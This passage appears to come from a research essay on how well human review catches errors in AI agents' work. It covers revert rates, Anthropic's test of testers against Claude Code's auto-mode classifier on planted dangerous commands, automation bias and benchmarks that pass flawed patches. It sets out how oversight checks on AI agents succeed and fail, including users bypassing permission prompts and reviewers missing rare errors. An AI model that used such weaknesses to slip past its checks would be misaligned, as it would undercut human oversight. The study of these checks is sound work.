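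People and agents may also have worked on different kinds of changes. When agents write nearly everything, people may keep the hardest and least familiar changes for themselves, and those would have a high revert rate no matter who wrote or approved them.

Even a comparison of revert rates between Intercom's agent and human reviewers would need care, because the agent refuses large changes and asks the author to break them up. If the agent and the humans were equally good reviewers, and the company reverted 0.5% of small changes and 5% of large ones, the agent would still have a lower revert rate because it approves only small changes.

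| Approver | Small changes | Large changes | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5 of 1,000 reverted | None accepted | 0.5% |
| Person | 5 of 1,000 reverted | 50 of 1,000 reverted | 2.75% |

The agent seems more than five times as good, although both approvers do equally well on small changes. Refusing large changes may still be useful, because small changes are easier to understand and undo, and authors who want quick approval now have a reason to write them. But Intercom could get the same benefit by having human reviewers refuse large changes too.

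Reverts also count only the errors that somebody noticed and decided to undo. A crash gets attention within minutes, but a function that gives a few customers the wrong date can go unnoticed for months, and by then a developer will probably write a repair instead of reverting. If AI-written code tends to contain errors that are hard to notice, its revert rate will understate how often it is wrong.

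The pilot also can't show whether the agent approves changes as reliably as people do. Intercom reverted none of the roughly 100 changes that the agent approved. But if the true revert rate had been 2%, the same as for frontend code written by people, there would still have been about a 13% chance of seeing no reverts. To compare the agent with human approvers, Intercom could randomly assign small changes to one or the other, then have someone who doesn't know who approved each change check them all for faults.

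Intercom's downtime figures are better evidence because they measure harm to customers directly. Over nine months, downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, so downtime per release fell by about two thirds. But the company was changing many other parts of its work at the same time, and people still approved most of the code.

The company also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This shows that human review isn't perfect, but it would be true however good the reviewers were, because people used to approve every change. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many bad changes they stopped, which a list of outages can't show. More usefully, Intercom observes that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure, other companies' failures and customers using the product in unexpected ways, rather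 than from changes to product code. No human or AI reviewing code changes could have prevented those outages, so money spent on noticing and ending outages may do more good than money spent on review.

### What reversal can't undo

Quick reversal limits the damage from an error only after someone notices it. Suppose the online shop takes 600 orders an hour. If a bad change stops all orders, the shop may notice within five minutes and restore the old version ten minutes later, losing about 150 orders. If a bad change gives the wrong delivery date on 2% of orders, staff might not take a complaint seriously until two weeks later, when about 4,000 customers have the wrong date. Restoring the old version in one minute instead of ten would then prevent only one or two more wrong dates.

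Restoring the old code doesn't undo the damage the new code has already done to data. The 4,000 wrong dates stay in the shop's database until someone corrects them. If the new code deleted records, the shop needs to restore a backup, and it loses its records of anything customers did after that backup was made.

Reverting a change doesn't undo effects that have already left the company's control. If a fault shows one customer's files to another, the company can fix the fault, but the second customer will still know what they read. The company can replace a stolen password but not a stolen medical history. Money is slightly easier to recover. A bank may reverse a mistaken payment if the company asks quickly, but a recipient who has withdrawn the money may not return it. paddo's logs include both kinds of fault in changes that Claude had already reviewed. In one, the software counted a refund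 twice, and in another, a user could read someone else's files.

Harm to people is the clearest example of what reversal cannot undo. A hospital that discovers an error in its dosing software can restore the previous version in seconds, but this does not help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. The Australian government could cancel the Robodebt debts, but by then people had spent years worrying about them.

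Auto mode focuses on actions that developers can't undo, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both policies work only if someone or something recognises an irreversible change before it happens.

That is harder than it sounds, because a tiny change that is easy to revert can still do permanent damage. A developer investigating failed logins might add a line that records each attempt. If the line also records the password, every test passes and nothing crashes. An AI reviewer may well catch the mistake. In an example from Anthropic's course, one flags an error log that would include a customer's name. But if the reviewer misses the password and the team deletes the line a month later, a month of customers' passwords will still be in its logs and backups, and with anyone who has copied them.

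## How often people catch AI errors

A person reading a code change might notice a password in a log that an AI reviewer missed. Whether human review is worth keeping depends on how often this happens. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The classifier also classified the same commands.

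The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so human review adds about half a percentage point. If the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier let through, but they refused only 6. This is the pattern Ghanem warns about, in which the reviewer and the machine tend to miss the same errors. It may simply mean that some of the commands looked harmless to everyone.

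The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this fall, but testers who click quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, so they may account for some of it.

For a developer at work, 13.6% is probably too low. The testers didn't own the code, and any who assumed that the test machine was disposable had little reason to refuse, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them refuse more often. The experiment also planted only one kind of error, the kind the classifier is designed to catch, so it can't show how often people would notice other kinds, such as a delivery date that ignores Sunday deliveries.

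Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, a week before it began making auto mode the default. It reports no false alarm rate for this experiment, in which a checker that refused everything would have scored 100%. The classifier is unlikely to be refusing everything, since it rarely blocked harmless actions in earlier tests. Even if developers at work catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch far fewer than the classifier.

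### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because nearly all the commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users' settings more strongly suggest that many don't think the prompts are worth reading. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

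Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, and nobody knows how many bad plans they accepted. Still, users reject plans 13 times as often as prompts, which suggests that they read the plans.

There are good reasons why they would. A plan is in ordinary language and usually arrives while the user is thinking about what they want. The user can also judge better than anyone else whether the plan is the right thing to do. A permission prompt interrupts some other train of thought with a question about the effects of a shell command, and the right answer is almost always yes.

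So people may judge an agent's purpose much better than its individual steps. If so, a company with limited human attention should prioritize reviewing one plan over reviewing 50 commands. The commands still need checking because an agent may not follow its plan, but on the evidence so far, machines check them better than people do.

### Following the machine's lead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each image was a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

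| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the grades wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from correct ones, so it overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. Sánchez adds that the AI's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

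People can also miss errors because an AI didn't flag them. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. But if the result carries over to software, a human reviewer who sees that every test passed and that the AI reviewer left no comments may read the diff less carefully than they would without those checks.

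People defer to other people in much the same way. The same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. How hard the advice is to check seems to matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people defer more when advice is harder to check independently. This is a problem for long summaries and large diffs, where a second opinion would be most useful.

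### Errors too rare to expect

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

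People also miss rare targets outside the laboratory. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that breast-screening staff found cancers when half of the cases had one, but missed the same cancers when they made up 1% of what seemed to be ordinary work. Detection also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A programmer who corrects an agent's clumsy code every day may still miss a rare change that leaks customer data.

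Psychologists explain the effect by separating two parts of a decision. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, such as a gun from a hairdryer, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter criterion, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

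The effect may be weaker in AI workflows. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but someone who approves an agent's code seldom finds that out immediately. They also found signs of publication bias, which would make the effect look bigger than it is.

Some of the misses may be easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many of them are hasty responses, and that people miss far fewer rare targets if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention instead. An undo button would let people correct hasty answers, but shorter sessions would do more to prevent lapses of attention.

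If the effect carries over to AI outputs, people will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. The table applies Wolfe's two miss rates to 1,000 outputs.

| Wrong outputs | Missed | Caught | Outputs reviewed per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35 | 465 | About 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | About 143 |

The better model is still much safer, since 3 errors get through instead of 35. But the reviewer now reads about 143 outputs for each error caught, and misses 30% of the errors instead of 7%. A company that tested its reviewers on a batch where half the outputs were wrong would expect them to miss fewer than one of the ten errors.

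Nobody has shown that these rates apply to reading code or case files. Most of the experiments asked people to find an object in a picture, which may take only a glance, while finding a wrong date calculation takes some reasoning. It seems likely that the effect would go in the same direction for code and case files, but how large it would be is a guess.

### Noticing an error without stopping it

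Reviewers can also notice an error and still not stop it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The instructions warned them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them. They didn't know that the researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

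The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors. The experts disagreed with the AI's score 44% of the time when the score was a planted error and 10% of the time when it was right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

These experts did much better than Anthropic's testers, but in easier conditions. They had formed their own view first, they had to judge every score explicitly, and more than a quarter of the scores they saw had been altered. At the same rates, most of their objections would be wrong in a workflow where errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, a reviewer would catch about 9 of them and object to 98 correct ones.

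The experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their scores. But the experts had already given those scores, and keeping them was often the right response to a bad suggestion, so the finding is weaker evidence of inaction than it seems.

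The result does show that an objection can easily be lost, because someone who saw only the final scores couldn't tell an expert who had spotted the planted error from one who had ignored the AI. The same thing happens in code review when a colleague notices a wrong date, writes "is this date right?" and approves the change anyway, so the error still reaches customers.

In one case, the AI caught an error that all 12 experts had missed. A biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they copy it before meiosis begins. One expert admitted to not knowing enough to judge, so paying closer attention would not have helped.

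### People and models together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023, found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. One would expect the combination to do better than either alone if people caught some of the AI's errors. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

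A person and a model together can do worse than the model alone because people also overrule correct answers. Experts in EduPanel caught 44% of wrong answers and objected to 10% of right ones. Suppose a reviewer has the same rates, and their own replacement answers are right three times in four. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, the reviewer corrects about 33 and spoils about 23, which is a small gain. If the model gets 950 right, the same reviewer corrects about 17 and spoils about 24, so the model would do better without them.

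This finding applies mainly to people who replace the model's answer with their own. At an approval gate, the reviewer may only send the work back, so a false alarm wastes time but doesn't necessarily put an error into the result. The models in those experiments are also old. People now do better than the AI less often, which makes the finding more worrying for anyone who lets a reviewer overrule a model.

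Later medical trials have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians have been trained in AI or use it in a collaborative workflow.

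Bad advice can still mislead trained physicians, however. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

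Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The 73.3% average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the whole drop came from the other three cases, scores on those fell by about 23 points. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

The best results for people and AI together come from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, in which two people read each scan. It also cut the reading work by 44%. Sánchez suggests that the results are better here because checking takes less effort. A radiologist can look straight at the spot the AI has marked, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to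 redo much of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Relins and Birks make much the same argument about police summaries.

### When people do catch errors

One of the simplest ways to raise people's catch rates is to have them examine the material before they see the AI's output. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) compared people who saw a computer's markings on a mammogram from the start with people who searched the image first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. This supports the condition proposed by Ghanem and others that reviewers should form a view before they see the AI's.

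Warning people that the machine makes mistakes can also help, as *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found. But the experts in the EduPanel study received a general warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

A warning about a particular case may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The physicians could use the traffic light to decide which recommendations to check more closely. A company could instead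 use it to send only the red-light cases to a person.

Planting errors also makes people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers scattered extra ones through the task and pointed each one out afterwards. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the extra targets. So if a company plants only security flaws, its reviewers may get better at spotting security flaws but not wrong dates. Planting errors also isn't always the best use of money. An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that it was no better than having a second person read each scan.

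People seem most useful when they can compare a result with its purpose. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist directed a team of Claude agents through three sessions at an X-ray facility to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. For every correction in the transcripts, the researchers then identified who had made the error and who had caught it.

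Of all corrections in the three sessions, 18%, 8% and 18% were agent errors that the scientist caught. The agents caught most of the rest, including some of the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong folder and a number off by a factor of ten. But the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, and often caught problems that required scientific judgement.

In one case, the scientist wanted the agents to be able to measure points as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct, but a fault in the code stopped it from having any effect. In another case, the scientist saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of packing, which led the agents to find a bias in how they chose points.

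The scientist found these errors by looking at plots with the aim of the experiment in mind. This fits the difference between prompts and plans in Claude Code, where people also did better when they could judge the work against a purpose they understood.

The study can't give a catch rate because it counts only errors that someone corrected, which leaves out any that the scientist and the agents all missed. It also covers only one scientist. A Claude model did most of the labelling, though human annotators and two OpenAI models confirmed most of the chains of events they checked.

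### Measuring a workflow's own catch rate

Anthropic's testers caught 14% of errors and the EduPanel experts caught 44%, but neither figure is a reliable estimate for a particular benefits office or software team, which would have to measure its own rate.

Airports test their screeners with software that projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the software tells them it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues. A software team could likewise add known faults to its agent's changes, as long as someone removes them before release. The faults should resemble the agent's own past errors and be about as rare, and reviewers shouldn't know when to expect them.

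Planting errors makes errors more common, so reviewers become more alert and the measured catch rate is higher than it would otherwise be. If the team stops planting errors after getting a good score, reviewers may then catch a smaller share of errors than the score indicates.

The team can avoid this by checking real work twice. Say that in one month its reviewers approve 2,000 changes and reject 30 that were wrong. A second reviewer, who has plenty of time and doesn't know what the first reviewer thought, then checks 200 randomly chosen approved changes and finds 4 errors. That implies about 40 errors among the 2,000, so the first reviewers caught roughly 30 out of 70, or 43%. Because this estimate is based on only 4 errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 73%, and it will be lower if the second check also missed some.

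A catch rate also covers only the output people read. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on scientific problems for a few weeks and estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months. If reviewers catch half of the errors in what they read but have time for only a fifth of the output, they catch about a tenth of all errors.

To decide whether to keep the approval, the team should run its machine checker on the same errors and fill in the same table as for Anthropic's experiment. The important cell counts the errors that only the person caught. In that experiment, it held 6 of 1,053 dangerous commands, but nobody has published the equivalent number for missing requirements, such as the Sunday deliveries. The team should fill in a separate table for each kind of error, because it may be able to drop approval for commands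 but still need it for plans.

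## Whether correctness can be written down in advance

Someone who asks a coding agent to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could reasonably want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops any number that appeared twice. A language model will typically choose the first without asking, and nobody can count its errors until someone decides which answer is wrong. Lahiri calls the difference between what a person means and what a program does the "intent gap", and points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right.

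Either reading takes only a line or two to write formally, so the hard part is noticing that there is a choice. A test on the list [1, 2, 3] wouldn't reveal the choice, because the correct output under both readings is the same list, unchanged.

### Scoring a specification

A team can test a specification much as it tests a program. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, showed how to do this with only a few inputs and their correct outputs. A verifier measures soundness by checking that the specification accepts each correct output. A script alters the outputs to make them wrong, and the completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

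One task was to find the numbers that two lists have in common. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every number in the result appear in both lists and that no number appear in the result twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong".

| Result | Correct? | Does the specification accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Yes |
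| [6] | No | No |
| [4] | No | Yes |
| [5] | No | Yes |
| Empty list | No | Yes |

The specification scored only 0.6 for completeness. It doesn't require the result to contain all the common numbers, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring a number to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists fixes this.

Of the 64 specifications that Lahiri checked, at least two others labelled "strong" were too weak. One was supposed to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it accepted any number at least that large. The method also exposed mistakes in the tests, such as one that listed the cube of 5 as 25.

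The score depends on which wrong outputs the script generates. Lahiri's script altered lists by dropping a number or inserting a random one, but real programs make other mistakes. The score also depends on whose intent the tests reflect. If the tests' expected outputs keep one copy of each number, a specification that requires this can score perfectly even though the user meant the other interpretation.

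### When a model writes the specification

Few programmers write formal specifications, so most proposals have a model write them. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had the same model read 96 clinical-trial documents twice and each time translate the numerical conditions for joining the trial into logic. The two versions agreed in only 59% of the usable documents and contained contradictory limits in 26%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the model was small and Maji gave it different instructions each time, first to follow the wording literally and then to interpret its clinical intent. But a company that formalises a policy only once would have no second version to compare, so it could miss such disagreements.

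A model that sees the code while writing the specification can also copy the code's mistakes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a program that might be wrong. Some wrong programs passed verification, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because it described what the program did instead of what was required. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this. In the online shop, a model that reads the old delivery code may well treat skipping Sundays as a requirement.

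Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose in *claimcheck* to translate the specification back into English. One model describes what the specification guarantees without seeing the original request, and another compares this description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the translation described removing the last item. The paper's 182 faulty examples, written in Dafny, a language for verified programs, had all passed verification.

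For Dafny, the average of the detection rates for good and bad specifications was 93% with this method, compared with 84% for simply asking a model whether the two matched. Stronger judges gained less from the translation. Translating may help people more than models, because someone who can't read Dafny can read "keeps one copy of each number" and realise that it isn't what they wanted. The second model might not flag it, since that description fits "remove duplicates".

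### SWE-Proof's 500 real issues

These examples are mostly small, self-contained exercises. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, produced formal specifications for 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent writes a code change (a patch) that must pass tests the agent hasn't seen.

In one issue, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the bounding box from only some of the points. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, a box that was far too large would pass.

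AI agents could see the correct patch and the hidden tests when they wrote the specifications. For functions that the new code calls but the patch doesn't change, they wrote assumptions about each function's behavior instead of specifying it, then ran the function on many inputs to look for counterexamples. A verifier had to accept a correct version of the new code and reject the original buggy version.

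AI auditors then tried to show that each specification was too strict by finding an input on which it disagreed with the correctly patched software. They also tried to show that it was too weak by writing an incorrect program that would pass. If either attempt succeeded, the specification went back for revision.

Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help with the 500 issues. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification systems.

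| What the agent had | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The issue and the places to edit | 88.2% |
| The issue and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification raised the success rate by about ten points, though about three of those may come from the specification revealing which functions to change. The other seven are still a large gain, but the people who wrote the specification had seen the answer. The experiment shows how much a correct specification helps once someone has one. The agent couldn't get the same benefit by writing its own, as the second row shows.

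Auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote without seeing the answer. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the task. A typical specification was right about the functions it covered but omitted others that the repair also had to change. Auditors rejected 92% of the specifications from failed attempts, but also 51% of those from successful ones. A bad specification is therefore a warning that the patch may be wrong.

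The study also found flaws in many patches that passed the hidden tests. For each passing patch, auditors tried to write a new test that it would fail and the correct patch would pass. After the audit, the success rate for the issue alone fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing patches, but 26.8 points out of 85 is nearly a third. Some of the patches that failed the audit may not be wrong, because a patch can differ from the official one in ways that the issue left open.

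Ma and colleagues also tried specifications in structured English. With these, 97.8% of patches passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also survived the audit. Almost all the patches written from formal specifications survived their final check, so the paper concludes that only formal specifications close the gap. However, a verifier compared the formal group's code with the specification, while auditors compared the English group's patches with the official patch. Formal specifications may still be better, but because the checks differed, this comparison can't show by how much.

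On a harder benchmark, the method failed entirely on 22 of 266 tasks. Most of the patches for those tasks only renamed or moved code, so there was no change in behaviour to specify. A project's maintainers may still care a great deal about such changes.

### Tests and the people who accept the work

The preset criterion most software teams already have is a set of tests. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 coding problems and keeping the best 500. At least six engineers later audited each of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

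Some tests were too narrow. One set required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description didn't mention, so a correct patch that used another name would fail. Other tests were too broad. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed. Even so, the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, all of which three engineers had vetted. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the newer tasks are broken too.

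Tests also pass work that people would reject. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge about half of the patches that pass the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to not fixing the bug.

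The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from people and which from agents. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so METR counts a 68% acceptance rate as 100%. Its figure of about half already includes this adjustment. The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. They were also 2025 models or older, so current agents may do better.

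Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 projects wrote criteria based on their own judgement. A patch must meet all the "blockers", the conditions a maintainer would require before merging it, and it earns points for other qualities. Programs check what they can, and a language model judges qualities like readability.

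One task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same either way, so an ordinary test can't detect the difference. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of the long warning will go there. A maintainer foresaw this and made it a blocker.

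The people who wrote the criteria also had to test them by writing a lazy solution that might pass and a valid but unusual one that might fail. In its own analysis, Cognition found 81% fewer misclassified solutions in this benchmark than in other leading ones.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for "thoroughness", which cover things a competent programmer would infer. For example, if a bug report mentions one faulty piece of code and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The best model scored 45.5% when the benchmark came out in October. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the patch the project originally merged, partly because closer checking found problems the original reviewers had missed.

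People can write down much of what a maintainer looks for, including matters of taste, but each benchmark task took its maintainer more than 40 hours. That much work makes sense for a benchmark that will grade many models, but for a one-off bug fix, reading the patch is much faster.

### Asking about missing details

Many specifications are incomplete only because nobody asked the user the right question. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, finds questions to ask by having a model write several programs and some tests for the same request, then running every test on every program. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks whether the result is right. Whatever the user answers, TiCoder can discard a good share of the programs.

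Suppose a user asks for a function that recognises lowercase words joined with an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether `aa_bb_cc` should match. If the user wanted exactly two words, they answer no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts three.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, to find the correct program, if there was one, among a model's suggestions. The programmers succeeded 40% of the time when they saw all five suggestions, and 84% of the time when they first answered two yes-or-no questions. When they had to supply the right output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

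Yes-or-no answers may be easier to give than worked-out ones. In one task, people had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the answer 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly approved it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved 3 if the model had suggested it. If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards the correct program.

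The study was small, and its questions shortened the list, which made a lucky guess more likely. Participants had also received a clear description of what the program should do, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a correct program, not whether they knew what they wanted.

TiCoder's method also can't find a requirement that every candidate program misses. If they all skip Sundays, no test will separate them, so the user won't get a question about Sunday deliveries. Plans may work better for requirements like this, since Claude Code's users often reject its plans.

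### When experts disagree

Asking people questions can't settle what counts as correct if they want different things. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Some may have been applying newer standards, and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. But they rated most of these patches at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that they differed mainly over the finishing touches.

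Disagreement between experts limits how closely any single criterion can match their judgments. Suppose two experts judge 100 outputs and disagree about 30 of them. A criterion can match both experts on the other 70, but at most one of them on each of the 30, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 85%.

Organisations often use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring work, to make judgement more consistent. This works best when the criteria are concrete. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks. They would have agreed on about 69% by chance, given how often each mark came up. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. An AI judge's kappa was 0.64 with one person and 0.69 with the other. Most of its errors were too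 lenient, which does little harm when ranking models but would let wrong outputs through if the judge were approving them.

Raters agree less when the criteria concern people's feelings or business judgement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user, but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored advice on management decisions, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.158, which is close to no relationship. An AI judge's scores matched the experts' average better than the experts' scores matched one another, but an average is easier to match because it is steadier than any one person's scores.

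AI judges follow a similar pattern. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), their agreement with people on answer quality was 88% as high as people's agreement with each other, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective rubrics. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people and an AI judge agreed most on image generation, the only task where the result could be compared with an external target.

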